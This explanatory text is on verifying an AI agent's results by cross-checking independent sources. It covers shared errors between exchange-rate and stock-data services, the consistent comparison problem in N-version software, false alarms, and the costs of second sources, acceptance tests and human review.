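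A developer can label fewer cases by testing more of the ones suspected to be hard, then weighting the results by how common each kind of case is. Suppose closing days make up 3 percent of requests, and two services share a mistake on 100 of 300 closing days and on none of 300 working days. The estimated shared error rate for all requests is then 1 percent. But finding no shared mistakes in 300 working days is still consistent with a shared error rate of up to 1 percent on working days, which would roughly double the total.

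Ordinary logs also contain evidence, even without labels. Every disagreement involves at least one mistake, and every shared wrong answer involves two. If *D* is the share of requests on which the sources disagree, the total of 2*p* mistakes per request must be at least *D* + 2*js*, so

*js* ≤ *p* − *D*/2.

In the shared-failure example, *D* is 6.8 percent, so *js* is at most 1.6 percent. Its true value is 1.2 percent. The limit depends on the estimate of *p*, which is uncertain by more than a percentage point with 1,000 labels. It is therefore more useful for detecting a bad pair than for confirming a good one. For example, if two services are each wrong on 5 percent of requests and never disagree, they share all their mistakes.

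### Common causes in an agent's cross-check

Two services can return the same wrong rate because the agent sent both the same mistaken query. If it asks each for "the rate for 1 January" and leaves out what the contract requires when markets are closed, both may reasonably return a rate from December. Time zones can cause the same problem. Frankfurter's older interface stores dates in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and its documentation warns that callers in other zones may request a different date than they intended. An agent in Sydney that converts midnight on 2 January to UTC gets 1 p.m. on 1 January, so it will ask every service for the wrong day. To remove this cause of false agreement, a separate process has to work out the date from the contract without seeing the first query.

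The two services may also share a supplier. EOD Historical Data, a commercial service, announced in 2020 that it would pass on the ECB's reference rates, which Frankfurter also used originally. An agent that compares the two would catch a copying error in either service but not a mistake by the ECB. Frankfurter now blends rates from 111 central banks and other official sources by default, and it can list the providers behind each blended rate, so an agent can check whether the services' sources overlap. But the contract requires the ECB's rate, and a blend of other banks' rates can only show whether that rate is plausible, so it is better to check the ECB's own file.

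Stock price services have failed together because they shared a source. On 3 July 2017, after US markets had closed early for a holiday, some financial services displayed test data from Nasdaq as real prices. *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%* (Martin, 2017) lists Bloomberg terminals, Google Finance and Yahoo Finance among those affected, and says that Apple, Google and Microsoft shares were at times each priced at $123.47. Nasdaq sent such test data every day, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017). An agent that compared two of these services could have found the same false price in both. It would have found the right price on Nasdaq's own website, which *Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies’ Stock Prices Crashing* (Corvo, 2017) reports was unaffected. Li and colleagues treated a vote among five sites as correct. Three of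 those sites belong to the same companies as the three services, so a vote that evening might have confirmed $123.47.

Li and colleagues found that this kind of dependence was common in 2011. Eleven of the 55 stock sites took their data from one company, Financial Content. Among the flight sites, one group of four had identical data because of redirected queries, and that data was right only 53 percent of the time. When the researchers kept one random site from each such group, the most common value for a flight was right 92.7 percent of the time, up from 86.4 percent. Flight sites disagreed with each other less than stock sites did, but their most common value was right less often. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to copied mistakes.

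A service's name may reveal little about where its data comes from. Reuters' *Google misquoted Malaysia ringgit's exchange rate* reports that in March 2024 Google showed the Malaysian currency at 4.98 ringgit to the dollar, when its weakest official level that day was 4.7075. Central Banking's *Malaysian central bank rebukes Google for exchange rate error* reports that Google said the rate came from an outside provider. Search tools can share a supplier too. When Microsoft's Bing went down in May 2024, Search Engine Land reported that DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and ChatGPT's internet search failed with it. The outage was obvious, but a wrong result from Bing could reach the same services unnoticed.

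Even if two services are independent, a single model may read both replies. It could mistake dollars per euro for euros per dollar both times, and the results would match. Using ordinary code to extract and compare the numbers removes this cause of false agreement. Two models reading the replies may still share a habit learned from similar training data, such as assuming that a missing rate always means the previous working day's rate applies. Models from different companies share somewhat fewer mistakes, but giving them the contract or replacing their recall with a calculation helps more.

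| Common cause | Change that removes it | What can still go wrong for both |
|---|---|---|
| Same mistaken query | Work out the request separately from the contract | The contract is unclear |
| One data supplier | Use the original publisher or another supplier | The publisher makes a mistake |
| One model reads both replies | Extract and compare the values with code | The code has a fault |
| Shared training data | Use a document or a calculation instead of recall | The document is wrong |

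### When correct sources disagree

The agreement formula assumes that two correct sources always match. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that correct programs can produce completely different outputs when their decisions depend on numbers of limited precision. An N-version system may then find no consensus even though none of its versions has failed.

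Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for invoices of $11,234 or more. Two exchange-rate services round differently, so one gives 1.12342 dollars per euro and the other gives 1.12338. A €10,000 invoice comes to $11,234.20 at the first rate and $11,233.80 at the second, so one program requests approval and the other sends the bill without it. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter, adds that programs that agree at one threshold can disagree at a second, so three correct programs can produce three different results.

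Rounding to whole dollars would settle this case, but amounts of $11,233.49 and $11,233.51 would then round to different values. Brilliant and colleagues proved that the only rounding rule that avoids this problem is one that turns every number into the same constant. With whole numbers, for example, a rule that gives any two neighbors the same result must give 1 and 2 the same result, then 2 and 3, and so on through all the numbers.

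An agent can often avoid the problem by comparing the rates first, settling on one and applying the approval threshold once, but then nothing cross-checks the threshold step. Brilliant and colleagues suggested that each program flag its result when a number comes close to a threshold, so that the voter can ignore it, though this leaves fewer results to compare. Neither remedy is enough for programs that store past decisions. If one program marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, while another continues to use it, the two may never agree again. Two agents that keep their own lists of trusted suppliers could diverge in the same way.

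Timing causes similar disagreements. The ECB publishes its rates at around 16:00 Central European Time, but EOD Historical Data said it updated its copy at 17:00. During that hour, two properly working services can return different rates when asked for the latest one. Asking for a specific date's rate avoids this once both services have loaded that rate.

Sources may also use the same words for different things. One stock site may report a yearly dividend and another a quarterly one. Most flight sites count a departure from the moment the aircraft leaves the gate, but some count it from takeoff. Li and colleagues examined 25 items in each field by hand to find out why the values differed:

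| Main reasons for a difference | Stock data | Flight data |
|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | 46% | 33% |
| Out-of-date value | 34% | 11% |
| Apparently a plain error | 11% | 56% |

The samples are small, but a conflict between flight sites seems much more likely to mean that one is simply wrong. Two models' answers can also differ only in wording, such as "31 December" and "the last day of 2019". Code that compares the text will raise a false alarm, and a model that judges whether the two answers mean the same thing can make mistakes.

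Two correct sources can still disagree, and the resulting false alarms waste people's time. In the independent example, if correct sources differ on one request in ten, about half of all alarms are false. A wider tolerance prevents some of these but also lets through real mistakes such as the December rate. Suppose it hides 90 percent of the cases in which only one source is wrong. If the agent uses the first source's figure whenever the two match within the tolerance, 4.4 percent of the figures it accepts are wrong, which is hardly better than the 5 percent it would get without a second source.

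### Choosing a check

A second source, an acceptance test and a question to a person catch different mistakes. A second source can reveal a plausible wrong number, unless both sources give the same one. A test catches whatever breaks its rule, even if every source makes the same mistake. A person can settle what the contract means, which an exchange-rate service can't do, but each question takes time.

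Their value also depends on what mistakes and delays cost. Take 1,000 invoices, of which 50 would be wrong without a check. Suppose the second source has the shared-failure figures from above, the test catches 70 percent of wrong results and rejects 2 percent of right ones, and a person always finds the right answer. A wrong bill costs $200 and a held bill $5. These figures are illustrative too, and the calculation ignores the cost of running the checks:

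| Method | Wrong bills sent | Bills held | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Second source | 12 | 68 | $2,740 |
| Acceptance test | 15 | 54 | $3,270 |
| Both | 3.6 | 95 | $1,190 |
| Ask about every bill | 0 | 1,000 | $5,000 |

Either imperfect check costs less than asking about every bill. The test alone is worth using if a wrong bill costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a delay. Asking about every bill is worthwhile only if that ratio exceeds 20, and asking about the bills that have passed both checks is worthwhile only if it exceeds 250. The ratio may be that high for a large payment that nobody can reverse.

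The row for both checks assumes that the test also catches 70 percent of the mistakes the sources share. If it catches none of them, 12 wrong bills still go out, and the total is slightly higher than with the second source alone. A second check should therefore target what the first one misses. For the invoice, comparing the rate's date with the date the contract requires takes almost no work and catches the substitution that two exchange-rate services are likely to share.

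When two sources disagree and nobody is available to ask, their past error rates can help an agent choose between them. Suppose one source is wrong on 2 percent of requests, the other is wrong on 10 percent, and both are wrong on 0.5 percent. When they differ, the better one is right at least 83 percent of the time. Kim, Vouk and McAllister tested a voting method that uses such records on 20 programs from the NASA accelerometer experiment. The method beat majority voting even though the programs' failures were strongly correlated. But an agent that followed the better source would still be wrong in up to a sixth of the conflicts, so it should hold off on paying a bill that can wait.

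Some useful checks need only one more request to the same tool. Dip and colleagues repeated a filtered count with a different filter value, because an unchanged count suggests the tool is ignoring the filter. This caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names in real research APIs. Together with their check that counts add up, it also flagged all 15 mistyped filter values that the APIs had silently dropped, with no false alarms. Of 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs, 61 allowed some exact check of this kind.

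A simple check is useful only if it rejects wrong results more often than right ones. Dip and colleagues also tried rules learned automatically from correct responses, such as the usual type or range of a value. These raised an alarm in 3.5 percent of runs with a fault and 6.2 percent of runs without one, so runs with an alarm were less likely to have a fault than runs without an alarm. SilentGuard therefore withholds a result that fails an exact check but normally only attaches a warning when a learned rule fails. After a learned rule has held on *n* correct responses, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2). The rule can block results once that estimate is 1 percent or less, which takes at least 98 responses.
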